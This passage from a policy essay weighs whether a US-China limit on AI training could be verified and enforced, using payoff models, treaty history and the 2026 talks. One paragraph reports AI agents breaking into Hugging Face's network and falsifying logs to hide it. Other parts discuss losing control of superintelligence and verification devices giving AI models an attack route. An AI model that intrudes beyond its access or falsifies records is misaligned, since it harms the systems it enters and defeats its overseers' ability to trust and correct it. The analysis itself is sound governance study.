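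A secret project would also be slower than these estimates suggest, because it could use only the chips it had hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government that openly broke the agreement could use all its declared data centers, but the other side would know immediately. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the other side could then abandon the agreement too. With monitoring in nearly real time, the violator would have perhaps hours to achieve something decisive. That seems unlikely unless the agreement had stopped just short of superintelligence.

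The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would win under Plan A at less than 10 percent and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentage alone. With the illustrative payoffs above, a 10 percent chance of winning 100, and otherwise getting 2, is worth 11.8 on average, nearly twice the value of complying. A reader of the group's blog objects instead that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit from honest compliance too. The objection is strongest if China could cheat for years before getting caught, because the penalty would have to be larger to offset what it had already gained from the delay.

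### When winning could be a disaster

So far, we have assumed that a successful violation benefits the violator. Suppose instead that a state which builds superintelligence alone has an even chance between controlling it, worth +100, and losing control of it, worth −100. T is then 0, less than the 6 the state gets by complying, so it should comply even if it is certain that nobody would catch it.

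This result depends on how confident the state is that it would keep control. With the same R and P, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Chance of keeping control | Value of winning alone (T) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 55% | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 20 | 78% |
| 75% | 50 | 92% |
| 90% | 80 | 95% |
| 100% | 100 | 96% |

Fear of losing control can therefore replace verification completely, but only for a government that is quite pessimistic. A government that thinks it has a 75 percent chance of keeping control needs almost as much watching as one that sees no danger at all. A smaller risk is enough if disaster is much worse than victory is good. If losing control were valued at −1,000, for example, a 9 percent risk would remove the temptation to cheat.

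Katzke and Futerman make this kind of argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant that superintelligence would be decisive and that states understand this, but argue that anyone who believes both should also expect a race to be disastrous.

The first danger is war. A rival would have reason to attack the project, as MAIM's proponents also argue. The rival might hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but it would then have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to be careful.

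The second danger is losing control of superintelligence. The sudden leap that would make it decisive would also leave the least time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat every other country's military would also threaten the survival of the country that built it. The third danger is that an American victory could end the country's democracy, because the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over foreign enemies.

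Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it doubts the other, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They think racing advocates who demand extremely reliable verification are tacitly assuming a prisoner's dilemma. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) makes a shorter version of the argument, saying that the worse a race would be, the less reliable verification needs to be for states to accept it.

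*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion more gradually. It starts with the prisoner's dilemma racing advocates have in mind and changes the payoffs as its argument proceeds. The paper stresses that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the numbers help show which step produces the conclusion. The last column below follows from these numbers.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
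|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The second step rests on several independent dangers, including war, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. The third step rests on the possibility that a small lead isn't decisive. A country might need to be many generations ahead of its rival, and the rival could steal the country's models or sabotage its data centers first.

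Even after these two steps, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better by racing if its rival races. The last step makes restraint attractive by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would limit the dangers of AI and that cooperation might also make war less likely. But someone who thinks agreements can't be verified doubts that such cooperation is possible. The paper accepts that verification and enforcement are both central, and says that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to fairly small violations.

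It also leaves open whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. It treats this case as unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and holding back makes the other less likely to. This is reasonable for a government deciding whether to start a race, but less helpful to one that believes a race has already begun.

### If the rival sees less danger

People who think the risk of losing control is small can accept much of this reasoning and still want to race. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would take the smaller risk and go ahead. An agreement would change this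 decision only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent. Verification therefore still matters a great deal, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

A lone violator might also face less danger than a country in a race. If its rival has stopped, it has time to test its models carefully. In his payoffs, Gan assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. Estimating the risk of cheating from the risk of a race can therefore give too high a figure. A violator that expected inspectors at any moment would presumably hurry somewhat, but the danger might still be lower than in a race.

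Another reply is that governments will discount the danger, however large it is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the threat of domination by a rival is immediate, while the threat from AI itself lies in the future. Its model assumes that each country values its own AI capability and dislikes its rival's. A country that slows down alone then always loses, so both race and neglect safety. The model doesn't include the danger of losing control among the things countries care about, so it can't show that they would be right to race, though it may describe how some officials think.

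This reply matters because the relevant value of T is the one the potential violator believes. Suppose Washington and Beijing both put the chance of control at 50 percent, but Beijing gives no weight to the bad outcome. Beijing then sees an average gain of 50, so the monitors need a 92 percent chance of catching it, although Washington would comply with no monitoring at all. Washington's fears can persuade it to sign, but they give it no assurance that Beijing will comply.

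Fear of losing control can weaken the penalty for a violation. The simplest penalty is to resume the race, but a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe might prefer to keep waiting. In one version of Gan's model, an immediate race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the leader's threat to resume racing is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. After about six months of safety research, the risk falls enough to make the threat credible. But with the cost of monitoring Gan assumes, the agreement can then last only about four more months before the warning time becomes too short to sustain it. A government this worried would need a penalty other than racing, such as sanctions or sabotage.

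A government could also try to persuade its rival that AI is hard to control. In the table of control estimates above, when a government lowers its estimate from 75 percent to 55 percent, the chance of detection it needs falls from 92 percent to 50 percent. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore help an agreement as much as a large improvement in inspections, if both governments believed it.

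## Whether China would comply and either side would admit inspectors

A government that would cheat whenever it benefited may still keep an agreement if it expects the other side to catch and punish it. Some opponents of AI arms control think this reasoning is too generous to China, which they expect to sign an agreement intending to break it. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. Dodge is a scholar there, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

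### The case that Beijing would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, an agreement would bind the United States more tightly than China. American companies would obey it because it would be enforceable under American law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They say China already does this with trade agreements, gaining access to foreign markets while using state power to prevent enforcement against itself. Second, China is behind in frontier models and hardware, so it benefits from anything that slows everyone else down.

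They also argue that arms control is the wrong tool. Missile treaties rely on counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector in the building would see no difference. They conclude that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are all unsuited to inspections or caps. According to a note at the end, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of the paper, from ideas developed in conversation with one of the two. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the passage dismisses inspection without discussing any of the methods researchers have proposed for AI.

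The phishing example is a good objection to a treaty that limits how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, which needs thousands of chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy relies on controlling those chips. They want strict export controls on hardware, cloud access, software and even "the chips already in the wild". To enforce these controls, the United States would have to find out without China's consent who was using American chips there, which is harder than finding out with inspectors.

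They concede that some chips get past the current controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. An embargo can still work if some chips get through, because it only has to keep China behind, whereas 10,000 missing chips could break the imagined deal at 10^25 operations. But this argument depends on how many chips inspectors would miss, and it would be equally strong if China's intentions were unknown.

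### What bad intentions add

If inspectors would notice any violation immediately and the United States would respond in time, China would gain nothing by cheating, even if it had signed intending to cheat. Verification is meant for parties that might cheat if they could, so the claim that China would cheat isn't enough to rule out an inspected agreement.

A government that plans to cheat makes the inspectors' job harder, because it will start hiding chips before the agreement begins and will study every sensor for weaknesses. The other side's suspicions also affect how it should interpret ambiguous evidence. Suppose a sensor in a Chinese data center records an odd pattern, which appears in 60 percent of months with secret training and 5 percent of months without. An official who previously saw a 10 percent chance that China was cheating should now put it at 57 percent, and one who started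 at 50 percent should now put it at 92 percent. The more suspicious official will respond sooner to a real violation, but will also accuse China falsely more often.

The contrast between the two legal systems is a stronger argument against a treaty without inspections than against one with them. In the United States, courts, journalists and disgruntled employees would help expose a violation even without foreign inspections. China has much weaker checks of this kind, so the United States would learn more from inspections than China would.

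Dodge and Hochberg's two reasons are also in tension. If China benefits greatly from an agreement that slows the United States, it would lose a lot from the agreement's collapse. In the earlier example, where a successful violation was worth 100 and the agreement only 6, deterring a cheater required a 96 percent chance of detection. If the agreement were worth 20 to China, 82 percent would be enough. This assumes that China would lose those benefits soon after getting caught.

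If China can prevent others from enforcing an agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg say it does in trade, then even perfect detection is useless. Their argument would then be that an AI agreement is unenforceable, which better sensors can't change. But trade enforcement often depends on getting China to change its own conduct. The simplest response to a broken AI agreement would be for the United States to resume training, and China would have no legal means of blocking that. Whether that would be enough depends on how far ahead the violator had got.

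### Cheating under three earlier treaties

The Treaty of Versailles is Dodge and Hochberg's main example of a treaty that failed because nobody enforced it. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and supervised the destruction of many weapons, but Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. As Dodge and Hochberg point out, the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to act. In March 1935 Hitler announced conscription and an air force. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than Versailles allowed.

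So the Versailles limits failed because democracies preferred to overlook Germany's violations, and more inspectors wouldn't have solved that. They might do the same under an AI agreement, which makes the case a serious warning. But the victors imposed the Versailles limits on Germany alone, so they had no matching restraint of their own to lift when Germany cheated. Under an AI agreement, both countries would be holding back, and either could stop if the other cheated.

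The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union had helped to draft it, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the military site but couldn't inspect it, and Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

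Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that cheating would go unseen. Amodei finds bioweapons a promising subject for cooperation because even dictatorships fear them, but the Soviet government built them anyway. A very large staff also kept the secret for years, which suggests that interviews and whistleblowers may achieve little in a country that frightens its citizens. However, a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons is easier to hide than a large data center, because it looks much like a vaccine laboratory and needs far less power. The case shows what can happen without inspections, but it is weaker evidence about whether inspections would have worked.

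The convention's response to violations was weak too. It lets a country complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. China also has a veto, so if an AI agreement left punishment to the Council, China could block its own punishment.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had much stricter inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it by 1991. Dodge and Hochberg describe the Soviet record on arms control as extremely poor, so the treaty is a fairly good test of whether inspections can work with a distrusted country. They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. The INF Treaty looks like a counterexample, although Gray's defenders could reply that the Soviet Union was already becoming less of an adversary when it signed.

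The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had detected a violation without inspectors, but five years of accusations didn't reverse it. The United States could safely wait because one new type of missile didn't threaten its ability to retaliate. If a violator were about to build superintelligence, five years would be far too long to wait, and even five months might be too long.

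### What Chinese leaders and scholars have proposed

Beijing has mostly offered principles, not the terms it might be expected to propose if it wanted an arms control treaty as a trap. At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi Jinping said China and the United States should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the Chinese readout in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He proposed that they continue discussing AI's risks and benefits, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. The readout mentions neither inspections nor a limit on training.

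China treats AI as a subject for arms control. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to devote a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang thinks this signals a more active Chinese role. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has also invited every country to join its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, and lists openness and "ensuring security and controllability" among the organization's principles. Dodge and Hochberg see the organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules. They may be right, but an organization without binding limits would give China few commitments to break.

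Chinese scholars openly acknowledge the difficulty of verification. An article on AI and nuclear weapons from Tsinghua CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to dialogue. It says mutual transparency about the most sensitive military capabilities will be difficult in the near term. American skeptics say much the same, but the article concludes that China and the United States should keep looking for ways to cooperate. An article in China-US Focus describes how each side's fear of falling behind leads it to invest more, which frightens the other.

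Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, expects talks to manage shared risks and build technical confidence but not to end the rivalry. Xiao also notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Zhipu have begun to speak publicly about general AI and safety testing. If Chinese leaders come to share these concerns about safety, they will have their own reason to comply. But Tsinghua CISS acknowledges in another article that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, and that the United States has supplied many of the proposed topics.

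MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more encouraging statements by Chinese leaders. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has a reason to look for such statements, just as Dodge and Hochberg have a reason to discount them. Speeches are weak evidence either way. An offer to let foreigners count the chips in a Chinese data center would be much stronger evidence of willingness to comply, because it would be risky for a government that planned to cheat.

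The United States, like China, has been reluctant to make commitments. The commission that proposed a crash program noted that China hadn't supported an American-led declaration on military AI. More recently, both countries declined to join the declaration from an international summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### Letting the other side's inspectors in

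There is a precedent for admitting Chinese inspectors to an American AI company. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors lived for years near a private company's missile plant in Magna, Utah, and checked what came out, while Americans did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. The Soviet inspectors watched the gates and could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they couldn't roam the plant or read its designs. An AI company might likewise accept inspectors who counted chips and read power meters much more readily than inspectors who examined its models.

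Chemical plants in the United States, like those in China, are also subject to international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If both parties to an AI agreement had this right, each could keep inspectors out of the building that mattered most. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared they would expose its drug companies' secrets.

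Dodge and Hochberg write, "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible." If they mean that companies would refuse to expose their models, the obstacle is consent rather than a lack of methods. Congress could compel the companies, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves expect American law to enforce a treaty.

Military and intelligence agencies would be harder to persuade, because they can't easily show an inspector which chips are used to plan operations and which are used to train a model. The parties could exempt some government sites and limit each to about 1,000 H100s, too few to violate the hypothetical agreement quickly. But the agencies would want more chips than that, and several exempt sites might work together, so the agreement would also have to limit the total number of chips across all exempt sites.

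American politics is also turning against giving China access to American AI. VOA reports that President Trump doesn't want to share the American technological lead, and in November an espionage scandal around the head of Nvidia made Chinese access an even more sensitive subject. A company that admitted outside evaluators, as Amodei has proposed, would presumably choose people it trusted. Admitting a rival government's staff is a much larger step. Both sides might more readily accept equipment they had both tested, or inspectors from other countries.

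China has its own reasons to refuse, because an honest count of its chips could reveal smuggled ones and the companies that bought them, which the United States could use to tighten its embargo. China would probably want the United States to promise not to punish anyone for chips declared at the start. The United States would then be accepting past smuggling in exchange for knowing where the chips are now.

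### The talks in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. Xiao notes that the two countries had held no official talks on the subject since May 2024. American and Chinese officials then discussed AI during trade negotiations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes these talks as the countries' first AI dialogue, though they were the first since the Biden administration's talks.

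After a White House summit, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they hadn't made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue isn't specifically about superintelligence.

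*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) explains that these arrangements do not restrict anyone's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, or voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental conflict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

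The incident channel could still create a need for verification. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could say through the channel that this was an accident, but Beijing would want evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. Those records might be wrong even if the American government was honest. According to VOA, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. An agreement on training would need a similar requirement, because a government can't accurately declare training runs it doesn't know about.

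Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but it isn't clear whether the promised exchange happened as a separate round of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next dialogue was scheduled for November. Bessent had said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

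Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that Xi again called for keeping it under human control. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them or of when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He said this would not affect the competition over AI, and in the same week the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

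Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This promise would be much harder to check than a limit on training, for which inspectors can count chips. They would have to observe secret military decisions to learn whether an officer had really judged an AI system's recommendation or had merely pressed a button.

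Jiang has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China can't use the same words for very different practices. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes this as one of several proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Xu (2026), in *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*, reports that Francesca Giovannini, a nuclear policy expert at Harvard, similarly argued in Beijing that arms control needs rethinking for technologies that governments can't count like warheads. Rules about behavior avoid Dodge and Hochberg's objection to counting AI as if it were a weapon, but they usually give inspectors less to measure.

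The November military understanding might hold anyway, because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. Both would have more reason to break a limit on AI training, at least if they expect to control what they build. Compliance with the understanding would therefore be only weak evidence that either country would keep a training limit.

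## What each strategy keeps if verification works

It isn't clear that China would comply with a limit on AI training, or that either China or the United States would admit the other's inspectors. But suppose both countries signed an agreement that stopped AI development short of superintelligence, let the inspectors in, and found that verification worked. Someone who favors a democratic lead, a crash program or sabotage because AI agreements can't be verified should then change their mind, unless they also have other reasons.

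### Adding one assumption at a time

The first case assumes detection alone. Inspectors have reliable methods and find every violation large enough to matter, though not necessarily soon. They might not discover a secret training run that ended in March until June. Such detection would refute the claims that agreements are not yet verifiable and that violations are undetectable.

If the agreement also provides early warning, inspectors find the run while the other country can still keep the violator from gaining a decisive advantage, so violations are no longer detected too late. Adding punishment makes the agreement enforceable, because the other country will certainly respond, and harshly enough that cheating doesn't pay.

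Better equipment can detect violations, but early warning also depends on how fast AI improves and where the agreement sets its limit, and punishment depends on political will. The test therefore shows what each strategy depends on, without estimating what inspectors are likely to achieve.

| Strategy | Detection alone | With early warning | With punishment too | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
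| Democratic lead | Amodei's objection to a mutual slowdown stands | It still stands | It falls | The danger of parity with an autocracy, and the value of bargaining from strength |
| Crash program (Aschenbrenner) | His objection to a treaty stands | Most of it falls | The rest falls | Reasons for the state to run any project that goes ahead |
| Crash program (the US-China commission) | No change | No change | No change | The whole recommendation, which never compared the program with a treaty |
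| Sabotage deterrence | Treaties no longer lack verification, but still lack force | Sabotage also has time to work | Sabotage becomes one way to enforce a treaty | Doubt that militaries would agree to a halt |

Working inspections alone would not remove the democratic lead strategy's objection to a mutual slowdown. Amodei objected in January that nobody could enforce an agreement with the autocracies, and detecting every violation would not have answered that unless punishment was also certain. By September he wanted a slowdown, provided China didn't overtake the democracies. A verified agreement would make it easier to include China, but his condition would remain.

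Anthropic's worry that a close race would discourage safety measures also weakens, because an enforced slowdown would reduce that pressure even if neither country were ahead.

The argument about bargaining power holds under all three assumptions. Anthropic says democracies need a lead to get favorable terms from authoritarian states. Inspectors can establish whether China is keeping the terms, but the United States could still sign a perfectly verifiable agreement that was bad for it. But bargaining power is useful only to a government that eventually bargains, so this argument supports negotiating later, from a better position, rather than avoiding agreements altogether.

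A training limit would also directly affect only one of the four fronts of competition that Anthropic describes, the capability of models. The other three are adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's political stability as AI changes its economy. Supporters of a democratic lead could agree to the limit and keep competing on those three, for example by helping American companies sell AI abroad. But they might worry about competing without better models than China's. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so if the models were equally good, faster adoption could put China ahead.

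Aschenbrenner's case for a crash program weakens as verification and enforcement improve. Detection alone doesn't answer him, because he thinks a country could win by openly breaking out of an agreement. Early warning removes most of this objection, because a violator could no longer count on finishing before anyone stopped it, but governments that doubted each other's resolve might still be tempted to try. Once punishment is certain as well, he has little reason left to reject a treaty. The deal he would offer China after an American victory includes inspections and a leading country strong enough to punish cheating. So he accepts that an agreement could work under these conditions, but thinks the United States has to win the race to create them.

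A government might also want superintelligence for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Barnett and Scher warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might rush ahead for economic gain. Verification does not weaken that motive, but an enforced agreement would stop governments from acting on it.

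The commission's recommendation passes every stage of the test, but only because it contains no argument about verification to refute. This is a weakness, because the recommendation gives no reason to prefer a race to a treaty that would work.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that a moratorium lacks verification, and they think a treaty needs force behind it. Detecting and punishing violations would provide both. Militaries would still want the forbidden capabilities, and although they could no longer get them by cheating, they could still persuade their governments not to sign.

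The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues already includes the expected change of sabotage from a substitute for a treaty into a means of enforcing one. It lists four things that would make the standoff more stable: espionage and sabotage, which a state can do alone, and verification and a "joint off-switch", which require cooperation. A state that got all four would have something very like an enforced treaty. Sabotage might then matter less than its proponents expect, because sanctions or a threat to resume training could be enough to deter cheating. It would presumably remain important against countries that hadn't signed and had no inspectors.

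### If inspectors can check training but not research

Verification is more likely to succeed only in part. Inspectors might learn to check large training runs but remain unable to tell what researchers are working on. Some rules may never be verifiable. IFP's example is a rule permitting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, only to make models safer. Barnett and Scher think it is currently impossible to write an agreement that forbids AI with harmful goals but broadly allows progress, because scientists can't reliably tell which systems have such goals.

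Unchecked research could slowly undermine a limit on training. IFP says developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of the same training compute each year. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold improvement, and IFP's figure is higher partly because it counts improvements made after the main training run. After two years of secret research at the tenfold rate, a country could stay within the imagined limit of 10^25 operations and train a model that would have taken 10^27 before the research began. At the threefold rate, the model would be equivalent to one that had taken 9 × 10^25. Inspectors would find no forbidden run in either case, because the training would stay within the limit. A small secret team would probably progress more slowly, since these rates came from the whole industry running enormous experiments.

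A verified limit on training would be awkward for supporters of a democratic lead, because it would restrict the use of America's main advantage, compute, and leave China free to use one of its own, skilled researchers. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and Anthropic describes Chinese researchers as world-class. Research also takes compute, so the United States could keep some of its advantage if the agreement capped the size of each training run but not the number of chips. China would presumably want a cap on chips. Judging by their stated aims, supporters of this strategy would accept at most a limit on the largest runs, and would keep the chip controls and guard American research more closely.

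Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout would return, because secret research could shorten the final dash to superintelligence. If that dash still required an enormous training run, inspectors would see it begin, perhaps early enough to stop it, but they might see nothing if a new algorithm made the run unnecessary. He would probably want a government project to continue its research at full speed while staying below the training limit, so that it could quickly resume larger runs if China cheated. The agreement would allow this, but the research would also shorten the time America needed for its own breakout, and China would have good reason to do the same.

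Proponents of sabotage could adapt most easily, by using inspectors to monitor training and spies to monitor research. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state needs only an undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service, to spy on most AI companies. But judging how dangerous researchers' ideas are is harder than reading their messages, and uncertainty about the danger would weaken deterrence. Barnett and Scher point out that large training runs may be fairly easy to sabotage, but that if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might get no early warning and be unable to prevent it.

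Those who want a halt would try to check for banned research by interviewing researchers. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each country's own authorities would do most of the interviews, and international inspectors would mainly make spot checks. This could work well against a company hiding research from its government, but much less well if the government ran the secret research. The draft also relies on whistleblowers. Its argument is that countries would sign only if many people were worried about AI, so some of those who knew of a violation would probably be worried too. However, a government could still staff a secret project with people who weren't worried.

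Negotiators could also choose cruder rules that don't require anyone to judge research. One mock agreement that IFP suggests for its competition would let data centers run existing models but not carry out the main stage of training new ones, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether an experiment was meant to make AI safer or more powerful. But the rule would also stop harmless training, which is why IFP fears that without better verification "pacing" could come to mean simply pausing.

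### How each strategy affects verification

The strategy governments choose can affect whether verification works, because preparing for a race or for sabotage changes what inspectors would have to find. A government that makes these preparations because it assumes agreements can't be verified might make those agreements unverifiable.

A crash program that relied on secret state facilities would be the clearest case of a strategy that makes verification harder. Barnett and Scher think early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, because countries may otherwise be unable to trust that others aren't running undetectable projects. Satellites would probably reveal a very large data center, so secrecy would mostly hide the work done inside it.

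Security measures could hide that work even from invited inspectors. IFP wants the government to build one chip cluster that could withstand the most capable foreign spies and a separate data center that outsiders could fully verify. It wants them separate because some verification devices would give spies, disloyal staff or the AI models another way to attack the system. A crash program would presumably keep its most advanced models in the secure cluster, which inspectors would most need to see.

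A single national project could also make an agreement easier. Barnett and Scher note that a government would have fewer developers to coordinate if it wanted to stop, and that the project could switch to building the technology for a halt if it decided its work was too dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting up a separate project from the start, at a Department of Energy national laboratory, to develop ways of verifying treaties on powerful AI. Nvidia would help under a defense contract, and Britain's Safeguarded AI project might help too.

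This would add little to the cost of a crash program, but two problems could limit its value. Barnett and Scher observe that changing course might require the people running the program to give up a great deal of power. China might also distrust equipment from a government that was trying to beat it to superintelligence. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement could reduce foreign confidence in verification technology even without a crash program, though it thinks the need for speed probably outweighs this.

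The threat of sabotage could both help and hinder verification. The unfortified, remote data centers that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend should help inspectors, because an isolated building above ground is easier to find and visit than a bunker. But a country that expects an attack has reason to scatter and hide its chips, and the list of sites it declared to inspectors would also be a list of targets. Mazarr's proposed promises not to attack AI facilities might make declaring sites less risky.

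Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to prepare more cyberattacks on AI projects. These could corrupt a model or interfere with the software that deals with faulty chips, and some would leave few signs of intrusion. A country that knew its rival had such weapons would suspect that a monitoring device from that rival contained one. This is an inference, but it fits IFP's concern that verification equipment can create openings for attackers.

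Chip controls could make verification harder if they led China to build its own supply. Barnett and Scher list this as a possible unintended consequence, because the United States could not then put future monitoring features into the chips China used. Anthropic doubts that controls have this effect. It points out that China started its main programs to support domestic chipmaking years before the controls, and still makes far too few advanced chips to compete. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient.

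This is good evidence that China would have wanted its own chips anyway, but it doesn't show that the controls added nothing to the effort. A chip supply too small to win a race could still be large enough to break an agreement. If Nvidia's output in 2027 were equivalent to 10 million H100s, the 2 percent projected for Huawei would be 200,000, or 20 times what a violator would need to exceed the imagined limit in a month. Inspectors could count these chips as they left the factory, but only if China let them in.

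If China kept them out, they would have to search for data centers instead, and this will become harder as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. After five years at that rate, a building with the same power supply could hold about ten times as much computing power.

The effect of tighter controls also depends on which chips they cover. IFP reports the White House's claim that the developer of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. IFP wants to end such access. That would probably slow Chinese developers, but it could also push them towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips inside China. The United States can at least ask the Thai government and the American supplier about chips in Thailand, and IFP says that a verification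 arrangement can't ignore compute in third countries. The same measure could therefore increase the American lead and reduce what American inspectors or analysts can see, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may be less of a problem for inspectors. IFP says that even China's limited chip production has relied on American and allied machines. If China remains short of these machines, it would probably have fewer advanced factories for inspectors to watch.

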